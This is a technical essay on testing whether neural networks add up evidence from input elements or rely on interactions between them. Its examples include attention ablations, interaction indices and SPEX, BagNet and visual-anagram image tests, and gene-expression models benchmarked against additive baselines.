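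For *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Every acceptable string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, while every unacceptable string did neither. A network could therefore succeed either by counting brackets or by checking their nesting. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested them on strings such as "())(", which have equal numbers but the wrong nesting. One group of transformers accepted nearly all of these strings, another rejected most of them, and a small third group classified them by their first bracket. Among transformers with two or three layers, the random seed influenced which rule a network learned.

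A structure-agnostic baseline, which is trained without access to the order or arrangement of the elements, could have matched all 270 models on the original test by counting opening and closing brackets, so its success would not have shown which of them checked the nesting. Such a baseline does not have to be additive, because checking that the two counts are equal makes the brackets interact.

It is also unsafe to credit interactions whenever a larger network beats an additive baseline. On the Twitter sentiment task, a linear model of text and image features scored 76.1 per cent, and a model able to multiply features scored 80.9. Hessel and Lee's projection of the better model scored 80.7, so interactions between text and image explain almost none of the gain. The gain may have come from interactions within the text or within the image, or from a better fit. Hessel and Lee therefore recommend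 reporting the projection of the best model alongside the baselines.

### Cutting the communication between elements

One can cut the communication between a transformer's elements by replacing its attention weights with a plain average, or by removing attention altogether, and then measure the loss. The result depends on whether one does this before or after training.

Suppose a trained network's accuracy falls from 90 to 50 per cent when averages replace its attention weights, but a new network trained with averages from the start reaches 90. The original network depended on its attention weights, although the task did not require them. Testing what a network can learn without a component therefore requires ablating it before training, since ablation at test time shows only what a particular set of trained weights depends on. A drop at test time is also harder to interpret, because the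 later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training and might fail for that reason alone, even if the attention weights carried no useful information about relations.

In *Why Attention Fails*, Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025) tested transformers that forecast time series such as electricity use and road traffic. In one experiment, they built versions of two designs, PatchTST and iTransformer, that replaced the attention weights with zeros, averages or a fixed learned matrix. Accuracy stayed about the same on most datasets. Using zeros, which removes attention entirely, reduced accuracy slightly on the electricity and traffic data, but using averages did not. In another experiment, they gradually moved a trained network's attention weights towards an average. The network's error hardly changed, while similar disturbances to the feed-forward layers increased it substantially.

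PatchTST divides a series into patches and ends with a linear layer that combines them. Without attention, each patch goes through the network alone until that layer. Apart from any normalisation across patches, the ablated network is therefore an additive baseline in which a patch's contribution depends on its position. Its accuracy suggests that adding these contributions is nearly enough for these forecasts. Liang and colleagues also made an artificial series in which each event depended on the previous one. The ordinary PatchTST failed to learn this rule, so its attention contributed little even where the relation between events mattered.

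Replacing attention with an average does not always make a network additive. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The input had three elements, the two numbers and an equals sign, and Yildirim fixed every attention weight at 1/3 before training. The networks still reached 100 per cent accuracy on number pairs that were not in the training data.

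No additive model could do this. Suppose a perfect solution scores the right answer 1 and all others 0. For any first number and any answer, exactly one of the 113 second numbers gives that answer, so all the averages in the projection are 1/113 and every answer receives the same score. Yildirim's networks computed the interaction after the averaging, in their feed-forward layers. Replacing attention with an average therefore tests whether a network needs attention weights that depend on the input. Testing additivity as well requires keeping the elements separate until their logits are summed.

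Some methods make ablation after training less abrupt. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, switched off random subsets of attention heads in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scaled up the output of the remaining heads to compensate. They found that the heads' effects on accuracy do not simply add up, particularly within the deeper layers, so switching off one head at a time can be misleading. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) describes a procedure between the two kinds of ablation. It trains a network normally for a while, replaces the attention weights of selected heads with fixed patterns, and then continues training so that the rest of the network can adapt without starting again.

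### Averaging over backgrounds

Removal tests become harder to summarise as inputs get longer, because each pair can have a different interaction against every background. Interaction indices from game theory reduce each pair's interactions to one number. The Banzhaf interaction index averages I(A, B | R) over all backgrounds R with equal weight. The Shapley interaction index gives equal total weight to each size of background, so the single empty background counts as much as all the backgrounds of ten elements together.

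Both averages spread a higher-order interaction over its parts. For the model of "not", "too" and "bad", they differ from the direct inclusion-exclusion formula as follows.

| | Direct formula | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Each pair | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All three words | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pair "not" and "bad" receives 1/2 because the two words interact against one of the two possible backgrounds. A pair can therefore have a non-zero index even if it does not interact by itself. Other indices set a maximum order of interaction in advance. With a maximum of two, the Shapley-Taylor index divides the three-way interaction equally among the three pairs, giving each 1/3. The Faith-Banzhaf index uses the closest model that has no interactions above the maximum. With a maximum of one, this model is again the additive projection, now for inputs from which each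 element is removed with probability 1/2.

In the three-word model, no word has any effect by itself, yet the additive projection accounts for 3/7, or 43 per cent, of the variation in output across the eight possible subsets of words. This is because the output is 1 more often when a given word is present than when it is absent. An additive fit can therefore explain 43 per cent of the variation in a network's output even when the underlying rule has no additive part in the ordinary sense.

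### Finding a few interactions among millions

An input of 500 words has 124,750 pairs of words and more than 20 million triples. Kang and colleagues note that earlier software for computing interactions was limited to about 20 elements. Their method, SPEX, handles about 1,000, on the assumption that only a few interactions are large.

SPEX writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of elements, where a term changes sign whenever one removes or restores one of its elements. For a pair, the size of the term is a quarter of the Banzhaf interaction, so the interaction of 1.5 between A and B corresponds to a term of 0.375. The method then finds the large terms in four steps:

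1. It runs the network on a planned series of inputs with different elements masked. A Fourier transform of the outputs sorts the terms into groups and gives the total of each group. If large terms are rare, many groups contain only one.
2. It repeats the measurements with certain elements switched from present to masked or back. A term changes sign if an odd number of its elements are among those switched, so the pattern of signs identifies the elements involved.
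3. It reads this pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique from digital communication that recovers a message even when noise has changed parts of it.
4. It subtracts the terms it has found from the other groups and searches again.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews classified by DistilBERT, a small language model, and on two sets of questions about texts, HotpotQA and DROP, answered by a version of Llama 3.2. The elements were sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP and the film reviews. The table gives the share of variation in the network's output that each fit explained on new random masks, where 1 means all of it.

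| Input | Additive fit | With pairs | With triples | SPEX | Terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 370 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | too costly | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too costly | too costly | 0.71 | 82 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 108 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | too costly | 0.58 | 77 |

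An additive model does quite well on short reviews, where pairwise interactions account for most of what it misses, but it does badly on questions that require several pieces of information. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found involved exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

Most of the interactions were of order below five, partly because Kang and colleagues set the error-correcting code to recover sets of at most five elements. The claim that a few interactions are enough is less secure for long inputs. In the longest reviews, SPEX leaves 29 per cent of the variation unexplained, which could come from many weak interactions, high-order interactions, or too few measurements.

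SPEX also needs tens of thousands of runs of the network per input. Butler and colleagues reduced this roughly tenfold with ProxySPEX. It fits decision trees to the network's outputs on random masks and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the accuracy of the fit on film reviews and on pairs of images and captions. The method works because the large terms tend to form a hierarchy. If a set of elements had one of the largest terms, on average more than 80 per cent of the sets obtained by leaving out one element did too. The trees performed poorly on artificial functions made only of five-way terms.

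In SPEX's representation, the three-word rule for "not too bad" has a term of size 1/8 for every subset, including the single words. A pure three-way interaction therefore forms a perfect hierarchy, so the hierarchy does not show that the smaller sets matter independently.

Later work has made the calculation more efficient and again found that interactions are sparse. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) computes the indices exactly from the trees and remains efficient when the trees are deep. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) extracted interactions for 20 inputs in each combination of language model and dataset, and nearly all the interactions were close to zero. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3 to 5 per cent of interactions reproduce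 a language model's output on every masked version of an input with very little error.

Such percentages can still represent many interactions. Ten elements have 1,024 subsets, so 3 per cent is about 31 interactions, about three times the number of elements. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also sets out conditions under which interactions must be sparse, but one condition is that interactions above some order vanish, which assumes much of what one would want to find out. Sparsity is also different from additivity, because a single strong interaction can reverse a decision.

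### When the tests mislead

Removing elements can create interactions by producing inputs unlike any the network has processed. For example, if a network outputs 3 for a complete text and 0 whenever a placeholder appears, every pair of words has an interaction of 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3, which reflects only the placeholder. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the options for replacing removed elements and finds a weakness in each. Zeros or average values can add a signal, such as black or grey dots in an image, while blurring leaves coarse shapes visible. It is safer to repeat the test with several replacements, including words or patches from real inputs, and accept only the interactions that persist. Random masks worsen the problem because they remove about half of the elements at once. LIME reduces it by giving more weight to inputs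 close to the original.

Saturated outputs can hide an interaction. Suppose the rest of the text gives a logit of 8, A and B each add 1, and their interaction adds a further 3.

| Elements present | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither A nor B | 8 | 0.99966 |
| one of them | 9 | 0.99988 |
| both | 13 | 0.999998 |
| Interaction | 13 − 9 − 9 + 8 = 3 | about −0.0001 |

Measured in probabilities, the interaction is negligible and even has the wrong sign. Using logits solves the problem here. Where only probabilities or yes-or-no answers are available, one can choose inputs about which the network is uncertain, so that its output can change in either direction.

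Averages over many inputs conceal interactions that are rare or that cancel out. Li and colleagues forced every attention head in their bracket classifiers to spread its weight evenly over the preceding symbols. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 per cent on average. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but wrong nesting, accuracy changed substantially, falling in some networks and rising in others. They conclude that finding no effect by ablation is weak evidence that a mechanism is unimportant. A similar but smaller effect appeared in Hessel and Lee's task about how text and image relate. The projection changed 14.5 per cent of the predictions, but many of the changes were improvements, so the overall score fell by only 2.4 points. One should therefore average the absolute size of the interactions, examine the largest individually, and include inputs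 for which an additive rule and a relational rule give different answers.

Finally, a search may examine too few pairs. If 10 of the 124,750 pairs in a text of 500 words interact, a test of 1,000 random pairs has about a 92 per cent chance of missing them all. If the test finds no interactions, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is still about 0.3 per cent of all pairs, or about 370. Masking many elements at once is more efficient because each run provides information about many pairs, but it still requires enough runs. When Butler and colleagues gave SPEX only a few masks per element, it did no better than an additive fit on most of their datasets. That result could have been mistaken for evidence that the networks were additive, but ProxySPEX found useful interactions from the same number of masks. Researchers can help prevent this error by adding masks until the fit on new masks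 stops improving, and by running the same search on an artificial model with a known interaction of the size they hope to detect.

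## Image classifiers and gene models whose evidence mostly adds up

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) trained BagNet, an image classifier that adds up evidence from local features without considering how they are arranged in the image. It can treat a wheel, a frame and a saddle as evidence of a bicycle, for example, but cannot check whether they are in the right arrangement. They trained BagNet on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and it came close to the accuracy of well-known deep networks. They then tested how far those networks were also adding up local evidence.

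### Scoring a photograph patch by patch

BagNet is a modified ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with 50 layers. An ordinary ResNet-50 repeatedly combines each point of an image with its neighbours, so its later layers receive information from a large part of the picture. Brendel and Bethge changed most of the filters that do this so that they process each point by itself. No vector in BagNet's last layer can then depend on more than a small square patch, which is 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The whole image is 224 pixels wide. Classification takes three steps:

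1. The network converts each patch into a vector of 2,048 numbers. Neighbouring patches overlap.
2. A linear classifier turns each vector into one score per category, which is the patch's evidence for that category.
3. The network averages the scores of all the patches. These averages are the logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

BagNet is exactly additive over patches, whatever it computes within each one, because the patches never interact and every image has the same number of them.

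Suppose a patch showing a wheel scores 4 for "bicycle", a frame scores 2 and plain background scores 0. A photograph with two wheels, a frame and two patches of background then gets a logit of (4 + 4 + 2 + 0 + 0)/5 = 2, while five wheels alone get 4. As Brendel and Bethge point out, five unconnected wheels count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of one.

Such pictures are rare in ImageNet, and the method does well there. With 17-pixel patches, BagNet's five highest-scoring categories included the right one for 80.5 per cent of images. This top-5 accuracy matches that of AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 drew computer vision towards deep learning. With 33-pixel patches, BagNet's top-5 accuracy was 87.6 per cent. The older bag-of-features models, which counted visual words, reached at most about 75 per cent.

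The size of each patch's score mattered little. Brendel and Bethge replaced the scores in the 33-pixel version with 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so the network only counted the patches that favoured each category. For some thresholds, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points of the original.

Because the contributions are exact, one can also see which patches decided a classification. BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by human fingers in front of a greenish background, because people often hold a tench up as a trophy in photographs. A picture of a cleaver was misclassified as a Granny Smith apple because the edges of sliced cucumber looked like those of an apple.

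### Tests on ordinary classifiers

BagNet's accuracy shows that summing local evidence is enough to classify most ImageNet images correctly, but other networks might use a different method. Brendel and Bethge therefore examined VGG-16 and the deeper ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, all classifiers from the mid-2010s that are now far from current.

The simplest test compared VGG-16's logits with those of three BagNets. The correlation was 0.70 for the 9-pixel BagNet, 0.79 for the 17-pixel version and 0.88 for the 33-pixel version. Brendel and Bethge treat this as only a first hint.

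In the second test, Brendel and Bethge scrambled the images with a texture synthesis algorithm, which generates a new image with nearly the same local features as the original but without its layout. Cutting up a photograph and shuffling the pieces would have created new edges and so changed which local features occur. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 per cent on the originals to 79.4 per cent on the scrambled versions, many of which people find hard to recognise. The algorithm does not work for ResNets and DenseNets, so this result covers only VGG-16.

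It is also a result about order and not about interactions, since a network can ignore the layout and still let a wheel's effect depend on whether there is a saddle. The third test, a version of the removal test, does measure interactions. Brendel and Bethge divided each image into a grid of squares and selected every second square in every second row, about a quarter of the image. They replaced each selected square with its average colour, first one square at a time and then all of them at once. If distant parts of the image do not interact, then

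drop in the logit with all squares masked = sum of the drops with each square masked alone.

In VGG-16, the two sides of this equation correlated well across images once the squares were more than about 30 pixels wide, so distant parts of the image interacted little. Interactions were stronger in the deeper and more accurate networks.

The correlation shows that VGG-16's joint effects were predictable from its separate effects, which is slightly weaker than showing that the joint effects equalled the sum of the separate ones. If masking everything at once always lowered the logit by exactly half the sum of the separate drops, the correlation would be perfect even though every image involved an interaction.

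Finally, Brendel and Bethge used BagNet's patch scores to choose which parts of an image to hide from the other networks. They masked 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels, about an eighth of the image. Masking squares selected with the 17-pixel BagNet lowered the average probability of VGG-16's leading category to 0.15, and that of ResNet-152's to 0.37. Squares selected with four explanation methods that had full access to the networks' workings lowered these probabilities less, to between 0.16 and 0.37 for VGG-16 and between 0.48 and 0.61 for ResNet-152. The networks evidently depended on much the same parts of the image as BagNet, although the experiment does not show how they combined those parts.

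Brendel and Bethge concluded that deep networks had improved on the older bag-of-features models mostly through better fine-tuning, and that classifying ImageNet did not require the networks to learn anything more. This conclusion fits VGG-16 better than the deeper networks, as Brendel and Bethge partly acknowledge, because interactions grew along with accuracy.

### The same pieces arranged as two animals

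A stricter test of newer networks uses two pictures made of identical pieces. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues generated pairs of images in which the same sixteen squares form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. They used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at each step. At every step, the model estimated what to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf and what to remove to make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant, and the procedure combined the two estimates.

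A network scores a point only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. With nine categories of object, random guessing succeeds 1/81 of the time, or 1.2 per cent. A model that adds up one contribution per square, regardless of the square's position, gets the same sum for both pictures. It must therefore give both the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them, so it can never score.

Some of BagNet's patches straddle the seams between the sixteen squares, where each arrangement creates different edges that could in principle reveal the object. The three BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, so the seams seem to carry little useful information. The table compares the 33-pixel version with three vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with attention.

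| Network | Training | Correct on ImageNet, first guess | Both pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33 pixels | category labels | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | category labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 75.0% | 77.8% |

The second and fourth networks have the same basic design and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP recognised both pictures more than three times as often. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7 per cent. The best of the 86 networks came close to human performance, and all of them were transformers that had learned from captions or unlabelled images. Doshi and colleagues credit these training objectives, but the networks also learned from different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective.

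Earlier attempts to make networks rely less on texture had little effect on this score. One method trains on photographs repainted in random styles, so that texture no longer predicts the category. Another trains on images altered to make the network misclassify them. Both make a network more likely to classify by shape when shape and texture disagree, but this can happen simply because the network uses texture less. Doshi and colleagues found that the two methods improved the recognition of both pictures slightly or not at all.

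A high score shows that a network uses the arrangement of the pieces, but not that the pieces interact, because a sum over piece-position pairs could also distinguish the two pictures. Doshi and colleagues tested for interaction more directly by restricting attention in a trained DINOv2, one layer at a time. When they allowed each patch to attend only to patches within one or two steps of it, recognition of the paired pictures dropped sharply in the middle layers. When they instead blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones available, recognition barely changed.

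DINOv2 divides the image into 256 patches, and at most 13 of them lie within two steps of any patch, including the patch itself. The first restriction, to nearby patches, therefore removes about 95 per cent of the patches, while the second removes about 5 per cent. Still, the first restriction did less damage to the ViT-B/16 trained on labels, which suggests that DINOv2 depended more on exchanges between distant parts of the image.

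Doshi and colleagues also tracked how the internal vectors changed from layer to layer. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained with captions, two pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar vectors, even if one showed a wolf and the other an elephant. From just past the middle of the network, the vectors for two wolves made of different pieces became more similar, and by the last layers, having the same pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar vectors throughout. The 2019 BagNet account still describes some classifiers fairly well, but it fails for the strongest ones in this test.

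### Adding up the effects of genetic variants

In genetics, additive models are often the baseline that other models are compared against. People differ at many places in their DNA, and these differences, called variants, affect how active their genes are. A common way to predict a gene's activity is to count how many copies of each nearby variant a person has (0, 1 or 2), multiply each count by a fitted weight, and add up the results. This kind of model ignores the DNA around each variant and any interaction between variants.

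Enformer is a neural network that predicts gene activity from DNA sequence. It combines filters that detect short patterns with transformer layers that relate distant stretches of DNA, so it could represent many kinds of interaction. But it was trained on reference genomes, standard sequences that do not represent the variation between people, and it was poor at predicting how gene activity differs between people. In *Fine-tuning sequence-to-expression models on personal genome and transcriptome data*, Rastogi, Reddy and colleagues (2026) trained it further on the genomes of 421 people and measurements of gene activity in cells from each of them.

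For every gene, the network received 49,152 letters of DNA centred on the start of the gene. It was trained to predict the difference in activity between two people, which focused the training on the few letters at which they differ. Rastogi and colleagues then tested it on 200 genes in 77 people who were not in the training data. The additional training raised the average correlation between predicted and measured activity from 0.06 to 0.28. Additive models trained on the same people did equally well.

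Two models can be equally accurate but work differently, as the transformers trained on brackets showed. Rastogi and colleagues therefore built an additive model from the network itself. They introduced one variant at a time into the DNA sequence, recorded how much the network's output changed, and used these changes as the additive model's weights. If one variant raises the output by 0.3 per copy and another lowers it by 0.2, the additive model predicts a change of 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4 for a person with two copies of the first and one of the second, even if the network would output something different for that combination. The additive model predicted people's gene activity about as well as the full network, for both familiar and unfamiliar populations, so the network's accuracy did not depend on any interactions it computed between variants.

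Rastogi and colleagues caution that variants typically lie about a thousand letters apart, so the test only concerns how their effects combine at that distance. It does not show that Enformer ignores interactions between neighbouring letters. Many proteins that control genes attach to short patterns of DNA called motifs, and whether a changed letter matters may depend on the rest of the motif. Such interactions would be like those within a single BagNet patch, where the network can compute anything. Part of the additivity also comes from the design. Everyone has two copies of this stretch of DNA, and the network processes each copy separately and averages the two predictions, so variants on different copies cannot interact.

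The network weighted variants differently from the ordinary additive models. Its most influential variants were more often ones that geneticists consider likely causes of the differences in activity, and more often lay at sites where proteins attach to DNA. A version of Enformer with random starting weights, trained only on the 421 people, was markedly worse at both finding causes and predicting activity. The original training had apparently given the network some information about which surroundings make a variant important. The network used this information to set each variant's contribution, then in effect added the contributions up.

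These data may also support little more than a sum. According to Rastogi and colleagues, ordinary additive models already come close to the limit set by additive heritability, the share of the differences between people that a sum of variant effects can explain in principle. Any improvement beyond that limit would have to come from interactions, which are hard to learn from a few hundred people.

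On 670 genes left out of the extra training, the network did about as well as the original Enformer or slightly worse. When Rastogi and colleagues kept the pattern-detecting and transformer layers fixed and trained only the last part of the network, accuracy on the genes used in training barely dropped. This suggests that the extra training mostly adjusted how the network used features it already had, rather than teaching it new rules about DNA.

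### Predicting what two genes do together

Deliberately changing two genes in the same cell might produce stronger interactions than natural variants do, since the variants between people are mostly weak and far apart. Biologists can switch genes on or off with CRISPR and measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. They cannot test every pair, because human genes form more than a hundred million pairs. A model that predicts the effects of untested pairs would be useful, especially for pairs whose joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

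Roohani, Huang and Leskovec (2023), in *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, designed a network that predicts how changing several genes affects gene activity. GEARS has one embedding for each gene whose activity it predicts and a separate embedding for each gene change. It refines the gene embeddings with a graph that connects genes with similar patterns of activity, and the change embeddings with a graph that connects genes with related functions. To predict the effect of changing two genes, GEARS adds both change embeddings to the embedding of every gene and passes the results through further layers. As in Deep Sets, the layers after the addition can compute interactions.

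Roohani and colleagues reported that GEARS could predict five kinds of interaction between genes, including synergy, where the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, and redundancy, where the two genes do much the same thing. For each kind, they took the ten pairs in which GEARS predicted the strongest interaction and counted how many actually had it. GEARS was more than 40 per cent better than the competing methods for four of the five kinds.

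Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) reached a very different conclusion in their *Nature Methods* benchmark, *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They tested two purpose-built networks, GEARS and CPA, and five foundation models, which are large networks first trained on data from millions of cells. The data came from a 2019 experiment in which Norman and colleagues switched on 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line. Each network learned from all 100 single changes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the effects of the other half. The benchmark used five random divisions of the pairs.

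They compared the networks with two very simple baselines. The "no change" baseline always predicts the activity of untreated cells. The additive baseline predicts

y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(neither),

where each y on the right is a measured level of activity. This is the formula for a two-way interaction with the interaction set to zero. The measurements are logarithms, so adding effects means multiplying changes. If A doubles a gene's activity and B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase.

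All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The main comparison used the 1,000 most active genes, but the overall result was the same for the genes whose activity had changed most and for another measure of accuracy. Both baselines ignored the pairs in the training data, so the networks had more information and still did worse.

### Finding the interactions

The additive baseline can never predict an interaction, so the networks might still have been useful for finding them. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked for real interactions across 124 pairs and 1,000 measured genes, which gave 124,000 cases where the joint effect could differ from the sum. It differed by more than noise would explain in 5,035 cases, or 4 per cent, with an expected false alarm rate of 5 per cent. They then counted a network as predicting an interaction when its prediction for an unseen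 pair differed from the measured sum by more than a threshold, and tried every possible threshold. No network found the real interactions better than the "no change" baseline.

"No change" can predict interactions because the benchmark compares each prediction with the sum of the measured separate effects.

| | Neither | A | B | Both | Difference from measured sum | Interaction within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
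| Measured activity | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Additive baseline | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "No change" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −3 | 0 |

The measured joint effect is an increase of 3.5, slightly more than the sum of 1 and 2, so the real interaction is synergistic. "No change" predicts no increase, a difference of −3 from the sum, which counts as a predicted buffering interaction, one in which the joint effect falls short of the sum. Predicting a shortfall wherever the sum is large is a crude rule, but it is sometimes right because buffering is the most common type of interaction in the data. Buffering accounted for 2.3 per cent of all measured values and synergy for 0.6 per cent, and most of the remaining interactions involved genes with opposite separate effects.

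The networks behaved similarly. They mostly predicted buffering and seldom synergy, and their synergy predictions were usually wrong. Two haemoglobin genes kept appearing among the strongest predicted interactions, partly because most of the networks predicted almost no effect when both were switched on, although each has a strong effect by itself. For most measured genes, three of the foundation models gave the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had changed. The predictions of GEARS and a fourth foundation model, scFoundation, varied, but much less than the real measurements.

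This is a different failure from ignoring interactions. The Enformer study compared a network with an additive version of itself and found that the additive version lost little, which is evidence that the network acted additively. The perturbation benchmark instead compared networks with measurements. Testing whether GEARS itself is additive would require comparing its prediction for a pair of genes with its own predictions for the two single genes, as in the last column of the table, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not report that comparison. A network that had learned the 100 single effects correctly and added them would have matched the additive baseline. The networks had larger errors than the baseline, so they may have misjudged the separate effects, predicted interactions that do not exist, or both.

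### Disputes over baselines and metrics

The benchmark also covered genes that the networks had received no data about, so there were no measured effects to add. None of the networks consistently beat the simplest baseline, the average over all treated cells in the training data. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found the same for GEARS and the foundation model scGPT on one common measure, the correlation between predicted and measured changes from untreated cells. They attribute this to the close resemblance between cells with different altered genes, apart from the altered gene itself.

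Critics replied that a prediction can score well on this measure without capturing how treatments differ. Suppose one treatment changes three genes by (2, 2, 1) and another by (2, 2, −1). The average change, (2, 2, 0), has a correlation of exactly 1 with each, although it predicts no change in the third gene, the only one on which the treatments differ. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used simulations and real data to show that a shift common to all treated cells inflates the average's score in this way. Ordinary squared error has another weakness, since thousands of genes that hardly change can outweigh the few that do.

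They propose measuring changes relative to the average treated cell and giving more weight to the genes that distinguish a treatment from the others. In the example, the changes become (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1), and a model that always predicts the average gets no credit. They also add an upper benchmark that uses half of the cells that received a treatment to predict the other half.

Mejia and colleagues also retrained GEARS to minimise the weighted error, and its median score on unseen gene pairs rose from −0.068 to 0.555. A perfect score is 1, and predicting the average can never score above 0. Part of GEARS's failure therefore came from its training objective, which had allowed it to make predictions close to the average. The improvement for unseen single genes was smaller.

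Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, go further and attribute the negative findings largely to the metrics. This objection is serious for predictions based on the average, but weaker for the additive baseline, which makes a different prediction for every pair and uses real information about both genes. A shift common to all treated cells would tend to make that baseline less accurate, because it adds the shift twice. Mejia and colleagues compared the retrained GEARS with untreated cells, the average and the upper benchmark, but not with the sum of the two separate effects, so it remains unclear whether GEARS now predicts pairs better than simple addition does.

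Better metrics have not always helped the networks, either. Viñas Torné and colleagues (2025) compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with simple averages on ten datasets, using *Systema*, a framework designed to discount shifts common to all treatments. On the established measures, the averages did about as well as the networks. One of these baselines predicts the result of a pair of treatments by averaging the cells that received each treatment alone, which gives half the sum of the two effects. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, concluded that "the jury is still out" and recommended choosing metrics according to the intended use. *The Delta Gap* (November 2026) found that a simple linear baseline still outperformed all the deep variants it tested on one large set of single-gene experiments.

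### Newer models and the additive baseline

Some newer networks do better on gene pairs. In *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, Yu, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained one network to represent the changed genes by their known functions and another to represent cell states. A third network connects the two and predicts a distribution of cell states, where most earlier methods predict only an average. Yu and colleagues tested PerturbNet on held-out single genes and pairs from Norman's experiment, and measured how much of the variation in activity it explained among the 50 genes that changed most. PerturbNet averaged 0.54, against 0.49 for a linear baseline and 0.45 for GEARS.

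Yu and colleagues also report that PerturbNet predicted many kinds of interacting pairs more accurately than pairs without a known interaction, even after they allowed for other differences between the pairs. It predicted synergistic pairs relatively well and redundant pairs less well. This is compatible with the *Nature Methods* result because Yu and colleagues measured how accurately the network predicted the activity of genes in these pairs, not how accurately it predicted the departure from a sum. If two genes together raise activity by 10 and the sum of their separate effects is 8, a prediction of 8 is fairly accurate but misses the interaction entirely. Many of their test cases also included genes that were new to the network, which have no measured effect to add.

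*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, supports part of their claim. It tested 13 methods on 25 datasets with 24 metrics. PerturbNet was the best at identifying which genes change significantly, both for unseen single genes and for combinations. Foundation models again made predictions that varied too little, and they underestimated synergy. The results depended considerably on the metric. For single genes, most predicted activity levels correlated above 0.95 with the measured ones, because most genes hardly change. Weak treatments looked easiest to predict when scored by this correlation, whereas strong treatments looked easiest when scored by measures of change.

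*Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* (Lorch, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the additive baseline most directly. Its model treats a cell as a system in which genes continually raise or lower each other's activity until the system settles into a steady state. Each altered gene has an embedding, and the model represents a pair of altered genes by adding their embeddings. The sum changes the rules by which the genes affect each other, and the system then moves to a new steady state. Because these rules are nonlinear, the combined effect need not equal the sum of the two separate effects.

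Lorch and colleagues predicted every gene pair in Norman's experiment and in a second one, each time with a model trained without that pair. They compared the predicted and measured distributions of cells, using the 20 genes that changed most. Their model was more accurate than an additive baseline, CPA and GEARS for roughly 80 per cent of pairs or more. On Norman's data, only a method that learns a nonlinear correction to the additive baseline matched it. When they compared only average activity, their model was still the most accurate, but its lead over the additive baseline was smaller.

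A deep network can therefore beat addition on the data where earlier networks failed to. Its lead is narrower on averages, which suggests that some of the gain comes from describing how individual cells vary. A better model of measurement noise could provide that part of the gain without any interaction between genes. An additive projection of the model's average predictions would show how much of the remaining lead comes from interactions.

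## Models that barely notice a change of order

Unlike a removal test, a shuffling test keeps all the elements of the input and changes only their order. It compares the network's output on the original input with its output on the rearranged one. If the output never changes, the network is order-insensitive. The texture scrambling that reduced VGG-16's accuracy so little was a test of this kind. However, an order-insensitive network is not necessarily additive.

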